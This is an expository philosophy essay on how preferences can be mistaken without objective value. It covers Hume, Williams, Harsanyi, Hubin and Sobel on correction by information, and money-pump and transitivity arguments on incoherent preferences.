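# Correcting human preferences by information and coherence when nothing is objectively valuable

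## How a preference can be mistaken if nothing is objectively valuable

Many philosophers hold that nothing has value independently of what people want, feel or judge. They therefore reject the old view that a preference is mistaken when it ranks things that are not worth having above things that are. Those who still think preferences can be mistaken usually propose that a preference is mistaken by the person's own standards, because the person would give it up after learning more or after noticing that it conflicts with other things they want. Theories of this kind belong to moral philosophy, the theory of well-being and the theory of rational choice.

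### Preferences and desires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective in that it belongs to someone. "Ann prefers tea to coffee" is a statement about Ann, unlike "tea is better than coffee".

A desire has a single object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, find the thought of it pleasant, keep thinking about it and judge that tea seems a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this theory, what people do about a desire depends on their beliefs, so a person with a false belief can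 work hard for one thing and end up with another. Desires also vary in strength, and in simple cases a person who prefers tea to coffee wants the tea more. Writers on mistaken wants use "desire" and "preference" interchangeably.

An intrinsic preference is a preference for something for its own sake. An instrumental preference is a preference for something because the person believes it leads to something else they want. Someone may choose fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well stop using the toothpaste, even though she cares about her teeth as much as before. Many preferences are both intrinsic and instrumental. A father can want his daughter to do well for her own sake and also because he sleeps badly when she is in trouble. An instrumental preference can be mistaken because it depends on a belief about causes,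 which can be false, but it is harder to explain how an intrinsic preference can be mistaken.

### Two ways of denying objective value

Something has objective value if it would be valuable regardless of what anyone wanted, felt or judged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains objectivity with the example of a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever people think, and everyone could be wrong about that. It is also worth $1,000, but it would be worth more if everyone thought it was. People who believe in objective value think the worth of friendship, for example, is like the diamond's composition rather than its price.

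Error theory is the view that value judgements are claims about objective value, and that they are false because there is no objective value. Atheists take a similar view of the sentence "God loves you", which believers mean as a truth but which nothing in the world could make true. Fisher's *Error theory* quotes a 1922 passage in which Bertrand Russell took this view of ethics. The best-known argument for it comes from John Mackie, who coined the term in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackie thought that an objective requirement would have to give people reasons to act regardless of their desires and purposes, and he found nothing in the natural world that could do so.

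Subjectivism is the view that what is good for a person, or what they have reason to do, depends on their own desires or values. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, is careful about the word "depends". A person's desires might track what is good for her in the way that a thermometer tracks the temperature, and a believer in objective value could happily accept that. Subjectivists make the stronger claim that the desire grounds the value: the thing is good for her because she has the right sort of desire for it. (Some philosophers use "subjectivism" for a view about meaning, on which "this is right" just reports the speaker's approval. That is a separate doctrine.)

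Suppose Ann wants a quiet life and a friend says that a quiet life would be good for her. An error theorist about all value takes the friend to mean that quiet lives have worth in themselves, and so considers the remark false. A subjectivist takes the friend to be saying something that Ann's own desires can make true. Both deny that anything is objectively valuable, but they disagree about what a speaker is committed to in calling something good. David Lewis, who defended a theory of value based on people's dispositions, doubted that either side was simply right. He wrote that the error theorist J. L. Mackie was right strictly speaking, but that loosely speaking the name "value" could go to something that deserved it imperfectly. He thought the choice between the two was "mainly a matter of temperament".

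Mackie may not have been an error theorist in the current sense. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, counts forty-six places where Mackie gives his main thesis as the denial of objective values, and none where he says that there are no moral values. Mackie also defended a moral theory of his own in the later chapters of the same book, which would be odd if he thought every moral judgement was false. Berker reads him as believing that moral values exist and that people make them. Moberger, in *Not Just Errors*, argues that for Mackie only some moral judgements involve a commitment to objective values. If either is right, Mackie, who named the error theory, was closer to the subjectivists than his reputation suggests.

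In *Inventing Right and Wrong*, J. L. Mackie discusses a thought experiment by R. M. Hare, who imagined two worlds where people care about exactly the same things, one with objective values built into its fabric and one without. Hare could see no real difference between them. Mackie replied that the first world contains something that validates some of people's concern for things, and the second does not. People in the second world would still change their minds about what they want, but they would have no outside standard for calling the earlier want a mistake.

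### Hume on unreasonable passions

The classic statement of how little can be said against a desire is in Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that reason can never oppose a "passion", a word he used for desires as well as emotions such as anger and fear. Some reasoning concerns abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and the rest concerns causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will clear a debt, but he must already want to pay it. Likewise, learning that one thing leads to another will not move a person who is indifferent to both. Hume concluded that reason alone never produces an act of will. He thought it followed that reason cannot hold a passion back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason has none of its own.

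Hume's second argument concerns truth. A belief can be false because it represents the world and may do so incorrectly. Hume thought that a passion represents nothing, so it cannot disagree with the facts. He wrote that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst does, or his being more than five feet tall. Later philosophers make a similar point with the phrase "direction of fit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to declarative sentences, which are true if the world conforms to them, and desires to imperatives, which a change in the world can fulfil. A mismatch with the world makes a belief false, but it only means that a desire is unsatisfied. Philosophers still disagree about what the metaphor means in literal terms.

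Hume allowed two senses in which a passion can be called unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a man fears an intruder in an empty house. Or a mistake about causes and effects may lead the person to choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases, Hume put the fault in the judgement rather than the passion. Where neither mistake is present, the understanding can neither justify the passion nor condemn it. In his most famous example, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. Nor does someone who accepts total ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort, or who prefers what he admits is the lesser good for himself.

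Hume also predicted that once people see their error, their passions give way without opposition. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious loses the longing when someone convinces him that it is not. Whether passions do give way like this is an empirical question, and Hume offered no evidence beyond the example.

To defend his doctrine, Hume had to explain why so many people feel that reason restrains their desires. He answered that some desires, such as love of life and kindness to children, are calm, and people mistake them for reason because reasoning feels calm too. If a woman holds back from revenge for her children's sake, her concern for them has outweighed her desire for revenge. So even if nothing is objectively valuable, a person can have grounds for resisting a desire, because she cares about other things.

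Some philosophers reject Hume's picture and think that to desire a thing is to believe that it is good, or to perceive it as good. Desires, including intrinsic ones, would then be open to the same criticism as beliefs. But if nothing is objectively valuable, this criticism applies equally to every desire, so it gives nobody a reason to revise one and keep another. If wanting company consisted in believing that company is objectively good, that belief would be false, but so would the beliefs involved in wanting solitude or wanting the world destroyed.

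### Three defects

Hume's doctrine leaves subjectivists with a problem. If whatever a person actually wants is good for them simply because they want it, nobody can want the wrong thing. Yet people often say that they wanted the wrong marriage, career or house, and they don't seem to be confused about what the words mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, few philosophers defend the view that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off. Sobel says that subjectivists themselves tend to admit that actual desires can fail to match what is good for a person. The cases that persuade them involve at least three different defects.

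A preference can be mistaken because it rests on a false belief. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. She could get exactly what she wants and be no better off. The extent of her mistake depends on why she wants to marry him. If she wants a happy marriage and thinks he would provide one, learning the truth removes her reason for wanting him. If she wants to be married to him whether or not they would be happy, her desire never rested on the false belief, and correcting the belief may not change the desire.

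**Inconsistency.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap for a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. This can happen even if she has no false beliefs about stamps. The problem is that she holds all three preferences together, and nothing in the cycle shows which one she ought to drop.

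**Ignorance of what something is like.** Someone who would love pineapple has never tasted it and has no wish to. Sobel uses this case to argue that something can be good for a person who does not desire it. The person may have no false beliefs about pineapple, and may even know a good deal about it from friends. But they do not know how it tastes, and may not be able to learn this from further description. Tasting it would give them a new desire, whereas correcting the mistake about Hume's fruit removes one.

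Hume himself listed only the first of these defects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his modern followers usually add the second, allowing criticism of preferences that are inconsistent or that derive from other preferences by way of beliefs. Some of them doubt that criticizing a derived preference is criticism of the preference itself, since the fault lies in the false belief, and this is close to Hume's view. Ignorance is the hardest defect to fit into that view. To say that the person with no desire for pineapple is missing something, one has to go beyond Hume and explain why a desire the person does not have should matter.

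### A person's good, reasons and values

Calling a preference mistaken also leaves open what the mistake is about. A theory may try to correct a person's view of what is good for them, what they have reason to do, or what they value, and the answers can differ. A man who gives a kidney to a stranger, knowing all the risks, may have excellent reason to do it and still end up worse off. Sobel notes that subjective theories of well-being have traditionally excluded some desires, even informed ones, partly to make room for this kind of self-sacrifice. He finds it natural to think that a person's well-being is an important source of their reasons, but not the only one.

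Deciding which desires to leave out of a person's welfare is difficult. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett starts from the theory that something is good for a person to the extent that they desire it, and observes that people desire many things that seem to lie outside their own welfare. He proposes asking for whose sake someone has a desire. For example, a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own.

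Valuing also differs from wanting. A smoker may want a cigarette but prefer not to want it, and it would be strange to say that she values smoking. As Berker points out, the noun "value" can mean a thing that deserves to be valued, a thing that somebody values, or the attitude of valuing it. People who deny objective value can still say a great deal about what the smoker values, and what she would value after more thought, without supposing that anything deserves to be valued independently of her.

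The main theories of correction address different questions, so an objection to one may not apply to another. Richard Brandt's test of desires and most theories that consult an ideal advisor, a fully informed version of the person, are chiefly about what is good for a person. Bernard Williams wrote about reasons for action. Sharon Street's constructivism starts from what a person already values and works out what reasons follow. If a fully informed woman would still choose to die for a cause, that is a problem for a theory on which whatever she would then want is good for her, but a theory of reasons can allow that she has reason to die for the cause even if doing so is not good for her.

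## Preferences that rest on false factual beliefs

A man who wants a gin and tonic believes the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. Because of this belief, he wants to mix some of it with tonic and drink it. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1981) asked whether this man has a reason to drink what is in the bottle.

Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Yet if the man drinks it, his desire and his belief explain what he did, just as they would have if the bottle had held gin. Williams denied that everything which explains an action in this way is a reason for it, because he thought that claims about a person's reasons also concern what it is rational for the person to do. He held that a desire gives someone no reason to do a thing if the desire exists only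 because of a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that doing the thing would help satisfy it. He added that the man who drinks is still acting rationally relative to his false belief.

The rule has two halves because the man's wish can be described in two ways. He wants to drink what is in this bottle, and he wants to drink gin. He wants the contents of the bottle only because he believes they are gin, so he will stop wanting them once he learns that they are petrol. He will still want gin, but he will know that this bottle can't satisfy that desire and will look for another.

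People rarely spell out which of these they mean. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. People also sometimes talk about what a person wants without regard to what that person believes. A bystander who shouts "You don't want that!" at the gin drinker is saying something true, even though the man is reaching for the glass. Jerzak (2018), in *Two Ways to Want?*, calls such uses of "want" "advisory". In these uses, what a person wants depends partly on information the person lacks. Jerzak argues that several prominent theories of what "want" means fail to predict them.

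Missing information can matter as much as false belief. If there is real gin in the cupboard behind him, the man has a reason to open the cupboard, even though he doesn't know the gin is there. Williams accepted such reasons only when the unknown fact bears fairly closely and immediately on what the person does. Otherwise, he thought, people would say only that the person would have a reason if he knew the fact.

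### Changing the probabilities and keeping the utilities

Most choices are less clear than this one, because no option is certain to give the person what they want. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, deals with uncertainty by attaching two numbers to each possible outcome of an option. The utility of an outcome measures how much the person wants it, and its probability measures how likely the person thinks it is if they take the option. The expected utility of an option A is

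EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

According to the economist John Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, the main conclusion of Bayesian decision theory is that a rational person facing risk will act to maximize expected utility. The expected utility of an act A is found by multiplying the probability of each outcome, given A, by the utility of that outcome, and adding up the results.

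In a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi explained that utilities measure how much outcomes matter to a person. In his example, Mr X pays $5 for a lottery ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000. The odds are terrible, since the prize is only 200 times the ticket price, but the purchase still makes sense if winning $1,000 matters to Mr X at least a thousand times as much as losing $5. He might badly need a car, for example, and $1,000 would cover the deposit.

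The formula represents a person's beliefs as probabilities and, separately, their wants as utilities. False beliefs affect the ranking through the probabilities, so correcting them means using more accurate probabilities and leaving the utilities unchanged.

Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes a man called Ron who has a bad case of pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly thinks drug B is, so he prefers B. To illustrate the correction with invented numbers, suppose that A sometimes causes permanent hearing loss and B never does. Suppose also that Ron assigns a utility of 100 to a cure with his hearing intact, 70 to a cure with some hearing loss, and 0 to an illness that drags on for months.

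| Outcome | Utility to Ron | A, as Ron believes | B, as Ron believes | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cured, hearing intact | 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cured, some hearing loss | 70 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Illness drags on | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Expected utility** | | **47** | **80** | **84** | **30** |

On Ron's own beliefs, B scores 80 and A scores 47. With the corrected probabilities, A scores 84 and B scores 30. His ranking has reversed, although he cares about his health and hearing exactly as much as before.

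A violinist with the same illness learns the same facts. She would rather be ill for months than lose any of her hearing, and she rates the cure with intact hearing at 100, the long illness at 80 and the cure with hearing loss at 0. With the corrected probabilities, A scores 78 for her and B scores 86, so she is right to keep preferring B. A doctor who knew everything about the two drugs could not say which one either patient should want without knowing something about that patient.

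Some theorists have tried to explain all changes of preference by new information. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* describes a model of this kind, in which the person's fundamental desires stay fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), doubt that it covers every change. They think that sometimes what people want just changes, without their having learned anything about how to get what they already wanted. A child who wanted to be a firefighter may grow up to prefer tax accountancy in this way, and the change doesn't show that the child was mistaken.

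### Facts and evidence

A doctor would take the corrected figures in Ron's table from the best available evidence, such as clinical trials. Someone who knew all the facts about Ron's body would not need trials and might be able to say what each drug would do to him. The evidence and the facts usually favour the same drug, but suppose that Ron has an allergy which no existing test could reveal, and that A would kill him. The evidence would still favour A, although the facts favour B. If Ron insists on B because he likes the colour of the packet, he is being foolish, even though the choice will save his life.

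Whether to correct a preference by the facts or by the evidence depends partly on why one is asking. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) imagines that a friend who knows little about finance asks him for advice. She wants only to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and she believes Megamotors is a good investment, but he knows the stock is about to crash. He says it would be perverse to recommend Megamotors just because she believes in it, since she asked how to achieve her ends, not how to do what she believes will achieve them. Hubin calls advice that combines her desires with corrected beliefs a hybrid evaluation. The correction in Ron's table has the same structure.

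A fully subjective evaluation uses the friend's own beliefs as well as her desires. It is the right way to judge whether she is thinking sensibly, and by that test she may be doing nothing wrong. *On Giving Yourself a Sign* applies the same idea to Bernie, who has a "subjective reason" to take a sip because he wants a gin and tonic and believes that sipping is a way to drink one.

An adviser has only evidence about the facts, and Harsanyi faced this difficulty when he defined a person's informed preferences as those the person would have with all the relevant information and after making full use of it. He conceded in a note that nobody has direct access to correct information. Someone trying to work out the informed preferences of another person, Ron, has to use the best information they have, which may contain errors, and two observers with different information may reach different answers.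 Ron himself will use the beliefs he already holds, so Harsanyi concluded that, by Ron's definition, his informed preferences will be the same as his actual preferences.

That conclusion is hard to accept as an account of what informed preferences are. When Ron reads the trial results, he will say he was mistaken to prefer B yesterday, and he will mean more than that he has changed his mind. He might even have suspected the mistake at the time, as people often do when they ask for second opinions. Harsanyi's note is more convincing as an account of how people estimate informed preferences. What Ron would prefer if he knew the relevant facts doesn't depend on who is asking, though he and his doctor can only guess at it from the evidence they have.

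### Whether ends need correcting too

In his chapter for Sen and Williams, Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences, which he later called informed preferences. Manifest preferences are the ones a person's behaviour reveals, and they may reflect false beliefs, careless reasoning, or strong emotions that hinder rational choice. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to choosing rationally.

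Harsanyi needed the distinction because he held two views that seem to conflict. He believed that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for that person, a principle he called preference autonomy. He also thought it absurd that people should be as obliged to help others satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. By making true preferences the test, Harsanyi could say that someone wants something bad for them without appealing to any standard except that person's own preferences.

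Harsanyi's definition of true preferences covers more than cases like Ron's. Correcting Ron's false belief about a drug changes a probability. Calming an angry man may change his utilities, by changing how much he wants to hurt his brother, and he may have had every fact right while he was angry. The case for correcting a false belief is much simpler, because Ron's own desire to get well is already a reason against the drug he asked for.

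On Hubin's view, factual correction never needs to go further than that. He calls intrinsic desires basic, and they normally include the desire for a drink of water but not the desire to turn on the tap. He argues that a basic desire for anything logically possible always gives the person some reason to act on it, even if the desire is a nuisance, as a desire to watch the late show every night might be for someone with more important things to do. He says nobody can give a reason for a basic desire, whether it is the ordinary wish to avoid pain or a bizarre wish to own a saucer of mud.

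Hubin can still say that his friend should not buy Megamotors. In his view, buying the stock is a bad idea because she wants to make money and the stock will lose it, not because her wish to buy it would disappear if she knew about the crash. Information identifies the means to her basic desires without changing those desires. A later paper, *Desires, Whims and Values*, calls the position "neo-Humeanism" because scholars dispute whether Hume had a theory of reasons for action at all.

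People sometimes get exactly what they wanted and find that they don't like it. According to Sobel, Hubin treats their disappointment as a sign that they never had an intrinsic desire for the thing. On Hubin's view, someone who orders pineapple and hates it wanted a pleasant taste and was wrong about where to find one. Sobel grants that this makes a theory based on actual desires much more plausible, but he prefers a different explanation. He thinks a desire formed under a false impression of something is, in a sense, not really a desire for that thing, because the person wants it only as they falsely imagine it. On this account, information can undermine intrinsic desires as well as derived ones.

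Both explanations give the right answer in the gin case and in most pineapple cases. To choose between them, we have to look at people who want something for its own sake but are wrong about what it is.

### A robot puppy

In one example from the philosophical literature, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. But Doggo is really a simple robot made by mischievous aliens, and it is not conscious. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in the way he does now.

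Many people who love a dog want that particular dog to be happy, and not as a means to there being happy dogs in general. If Alfred loves Doggo in this way, his wish for Doggo's happiness is intrinsic, and a replacement will not give him what he wanted. Some dog owners may be more like the gin drinker. They want to make a conscious puppy happy, and taking a dog like Doggo to the park doesn't achieve that, so they should get a real puppy.

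The fact still matters, because a thing that feels nothing cannot be happy, whatever Alfred does for it. Hume's view allows for this case, since he accepted that a passion may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, and the conscious puppy doesn't exist. In Harsanyi's fuller account, people deliberating about what they want rely on assumptions about each option's attributes, including those that make it worth wanting for its own sake. Someone may choose a concert for the musical qualities she expects it to have and be wrong about them, just as Alfred was wrong to assume that Doggo had feelings. Harsanyi concludes that reason can suggest ends as well as means, which he presents as a departure from Hume. But he stays close to Hume in holding that once the facts are settled, people's psychological drives determine what they want.

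Expected utility can't settle whether Alfred has corrected a means or changed an end, because whether his probabilities or his utilities changed depends on how we describe the outcomes. If the outcome is "Doggo goes to the park", its utility for Alfred was high before he learned the truth and is low afterwards. If the outcomes are "a puppy enjoys the park" and "a machine rolls around the park", his utilities stay the same and only the probabilities change. Mr X's lottery ticket has the same ambiguity, because the high utility he gives to $1,000 depends on his belief that $1,000 is enough for the deposit on a car.

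The better test is what Alfred cared about before he knew. If he cared about Doggo's feelings, the news has corrected him without changing his ends. But he might love the robot anyway. He could no longer sensibly try to make it happy, but he could want to keep it in good repair without making any factual mistake. Some owners' love may have been neither conditional on the puppy's feelings nor independent of them, because it never occurred to them that a puppy could lack feelings. If they lose interest in the robot, it may be unclear whether this reveals what they wanted all along or is a new attitude. Hubin's view works badly here because it requires a fact about the owner's basic desires before the news. Sobel's view requires only the owner's reaction to an accurate picture of the robot, but its defenders must then explain why a reaction the owner had never had should count as what he really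 wanted.

### Devotion to a god who does not exist

Suppose a nun has spent her life in a convent trying to please God, but there is no God. While the gin drinker can try another bottle, no other way of life would achieve the nun's aim.

Hubin discusses a similar case in mathematics, in which a woman wants to prove a theorem that, unknown to anyone, is unprovable. She has a reason to try if we judge by her own beliefs, but if we judge by corrected beliefs, her desire gives her no reason to do anything, because no action would be a means to satisfying it. Hubin is writing about desires that are logically impossible to satisfy, and a god's existence may not be a matter of logic, but the same reasoning applies to any desire that nothing could satisfy.

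In the formula, the nun's utility for pleasing God can stay unchanged. The correction sets the probability of pleasing God to zero under every option, so this utility no longer affects the ranking. If she assigned a utility of 1,000 to pleasing God, 20 to the company of her friends in the convent, and 35 to the comforts of life outside, staying was far better before the correction. Leaving is now better, by 35 to 20, but this corrected preference rests entirely on the things she cared about least. Correction by the evidence may give a different result. If the evidence left a one in twenty chance that God exists and that staying would please him, that chance would add 50 to the expected utility of staying, and she should stay.

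Some of her devotion may have served aims that don't depend on God's existence. If she wanted to help the poor for their own sake, she can go on doing so as a nurse. If she helped them only because she thought God had commanded it, the correction removes that reason too. She may come to want new things, but she can't infer what they should be from the fact that there is no God.

### Desires that outlive the belief behind them

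A man takes up running because he believes it will cure his asthma. He eventually learns that it can't, but by then he loves running and doesn't want to stop.

Williams said that a desire gives no reason if its existence depends on a false belief. He wrote in the present tense, so his rule doesn't exclude the runner's desire, which came from a false belief but no longer depends on one. Hubin says explicitly that whether a desire is basic doesn't depend on its history. He imagines a woman who has turned on taps to get a cool drink so often that she now wants to turn them on for its own sake. Whether that desire is basic depends on how it relates to her other desires and beliefs now. So the truth about asthma corrects neither a means nor an end for the runner, though it would have corrected a means if he had learned it in the first week.

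Harsanyi calls the process by which means turn into ends "transmutation". It can happen without any false belief, as when an engineering student learns mathematics for his calculations and comes to find it fascinating. Harsanyi thinks transmutation often makes people's lives more meaningful, but can also lead them to organize their lives around making money, seeking status or keeping fit, and to neglect things they would value more if they were better informed. If the runner has given up his friends for his training, the fact that might count against his choice is how much he would enjoy their company if he saw them again, not his old mistake about asthma.

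## Preferences that contradict one another

A person can have every fact right and still have preferences that contradict one another. The stamp collector who paid thirty cents to get back her own stamp had no false beliefs about stamps. An observer can find conflicts like hers by comparing her preferences with one another, without first deciding which stamps are worth having. This method appeals to anyone who wants to correct preferences but denies that anything is objectively valuable.

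### Three conditions

Decision theorists define these conflicts with the relation "at least as preferred as". A person strictly prefers X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. She is indifferent between them if each is at least as preferred as the other. Her preferences are transitive if, whenever X is at least as preferred as Y and Y is at least as preferred as Z, X is at least as preferred as Z.

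A cycle of strict preferences breaks this condition, and a sensible person can have one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one.

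Preferences are complete if, for any X and Y, either X is at least as preferred as Y or Y is at least as preferred as X. Jean-Paul Sartre described a man torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. If the man were exactly indifferent, a small bonus on one side, such as slightly better army pay, would make him prefer that side. If he still has no preference with the bonus, he has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, and his preferences are incomplete. His preferences can be complete even if he has never thought about some pair of options, because Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things if one compares them. A calculator can similarly add two numbers without having stored their sum.

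Means-end consistency is a condition on intentions. It requires that if a person intends an end, and believes she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, then she intends the means. A woman violates it if she intends to run a marathon in April, believes she can't do so unless she intends to train, and does not intend to train. She would not violate it if she merely wanted to run a marathon, because people want many things that they sensibly never pursue.

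Someone can meet all three conditions with unrelated preferences, such as a liking for sardines, chess and rain. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that coherent attitudes must also support one another, and Michael Smith's theory of reasons requires desires to form a systematically justified whole. The arguments below concern only whether preferences conflict.

### The dean's three contracts

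The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that they expose a person to losses like the stamp collector's. Gustafsson retells the original example, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A university has offered a woman a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean could also offer her an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank costs her only a little pay, but she prefers C to A because it pays a lot more.

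The dean charges her $20 for each exchange, first from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A. She ends up with A again but is $60 poorer, and he can repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call someone who can be exploited this way a money pump.

Gustafsson needs several premises to conclude that her preferences are irrational. One is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. Another is that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. A third is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what one can still bring about when making it. The last is that preferences that would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational even if that situation never arises.

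Most people will never meet such a dean. Gustafsson replies that he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do any harm, and that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. This is a fair defence of his conclusion, but it makes the argument less likely to persuade someone with cyclic preferences to change them. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on why people who deny objective ethical truth should do ethics at all, imagines someone who roughly estimates what a cycle will cost, finds the sum small, and decides to accept it.

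### Looking ahead

If the applicant knows all the dean's offers in advance, she can protect herself by reasoning backwards from the last one. She foresees that if she accepts B, she will then pay to get A back, having spent $60 in total. She would rather keep C, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second. She has spent $20 and has a contract she prefers to her original one.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a scheme that defeats this defence by putting the payment first. The dean tells the applicant that for $20 he will leave her with A and go away. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B, and if she refuses that, he will offer to exchange A for C. These exchanges are free, and he will make no offers after the third.

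| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | C |
| Second | B | C, because she would accept the third offer | B |
| First | A, less $20 | B, because she would accept the second offer | A, less $20 |

She pays the $20. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing three times, but she knows she would not refuse the third time. Earlier schemes relied on the assumption that a person would still trust her own good sense after acting irrationally. This scheme doesn't need that assumption because the rational choice at each stage ends the game.

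### Sticking to a plan, and refusing to trade

The applicant might instead resolve at the start to keep A whatever the dean offers. Gustafsson asks how this resolution would work. If she still prefers C when the third offer comes, she must choose against her preference, which he considers irrational. If the resolution changes her preferences, she escapes by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is the argument's recommendation. If it makes her unable to accept, she has in effect removed one of her later options, and the dean's original scheme gave her no way to do that.

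Carlsmith doesn't accept that it is irrational to keep a commitment against one's later preferences. Many people keep to a diet when they would rather have cake, and few would call them irrational. But the dieter's preference usually changes when the cake arrives. The applicant preferred C to A when she made the plan and still does, so there was no change of preference for the plan to guard against. Her plan saves her $20 by making her act as if she preferred A to C, so in practice she has already overruled one of her three preferences.

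She could also refuse to pay the dean anything. But if she wouldn't give up a cent, or anything else she cares about, to have A rather than B, it is doubtful that she prefers A. Or she might hate being exploited, and so prefer B to having A after being exploited, though she otherwise prefers A to B. Gustafsson answers that in the original scheme, she has already lost the chance to have A for free by the time of the last trade, and he thinks it irrational to care about that lost chance for its own sake. Here he is judging one of her preferences rather than arguing from their structure, and someone who hates being exploited may see no reason to agree.

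### Treating options as incomparable

Perhaps the applicant never preferred C to A, but couldn't compare a much better rank with much better pay. She still prefers A to B and B to C. Her preferences are still not transitive, but they no longer form a cycle. She need not accept C at the third offer, so the scheme in the table no longer forces her to pay.

Gustafsson thinks that preferential gaps are irrational too. Suppose Sartre's man is set to stay with his mother. Someone offers to let him join the army instead, and then to let him go back to staying with his mother, but with $100 less. Neither time does he prefer what he has to what he is offered, but if he accepts both offers he loses $100 for nothing. He need not accept both, however, and may well stop at the army. Gustafsson replies that a careful person would refuse the first offer, because accepting it can lead to a loss and cannot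 lead to anything he prefers to staying with his mother. Gustafsson then constructs a longer series of offers in which the same caution makes the man pay a small sum at the start to avoid the risk of losing more through his own later choices.

This argument is less convincing than the one against cycles. It would fail if rationality required people to keep to a plan unless they preferred to depart from it. Gustafsson concedes this, but sees nothing irrational in departing from a plan when one has no preference either way. Even if he is right, the man with a gap could adopt that requirement as his own policy and never have to act against a preference, whereas the woman with a cycle has to overrule one. It is also hard to see what the man has got wrong by his own standards, since he doesn't contradict himself by leaving his preference between his mother and his country unsettled.

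### Describing a cycle away

The argument against cycles has a more serious difficulty. A man chooses between staying at home, visiting Rome and going mountaineering. He prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. He explains that staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. So staying at home is really two outcomes, and his preferences do not form a cycle. He ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and home as a coward last.

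His explanation seems reasonable, but the job applicant can likewise claim that a full professorship when the alternative was an associate post is a different outcome from one when the alternative was an assistant post. Anyone with cyclic preferences can do the same, so if every redescription is acceptable, transitivity no longer forbids anything. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović discusses how theorists often redescribe outcomes to protect transitivity from apparent counterexamples.

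In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, John Broome (1993) uses this problem against followers of Hume. He distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think no preferences are irrational, from moderate ones, who think some patterns of preference are irrational but no single preference is irrational by itself. Someone who denies objective value and still wants to criticize cycles would naturally take the moderate position, but Broome argues that it is unstable. To stop the applicant from redescribing her options so that the cycle disappears, a moderate must say that it is irrational for her to care about the difference between her two full professorships. Humeans say reason cannot make such judgements about what is worth caring about.

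Broome's rule distinguishes two outcomes exactly when it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson adjusts it slightly, so that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Either rule lets the traveller keep his distinction if he may rationally care about cowardice. Applying either one requires deciding what people may rationally care about, and Gustafsson says that his limit on preferences departs from purely formal decision theory.

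*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already captures everything relevant to the person choosing, and so provides no way to judge whether the description is legitimate. On this approach, the moderate Humean can reply that the applicant's own concerns determine how many outcomes there are. If she doesn't care which other contract was on the desk, her preferences form a cycle. The traveller avoids a cycle if he really does care about cowardice.

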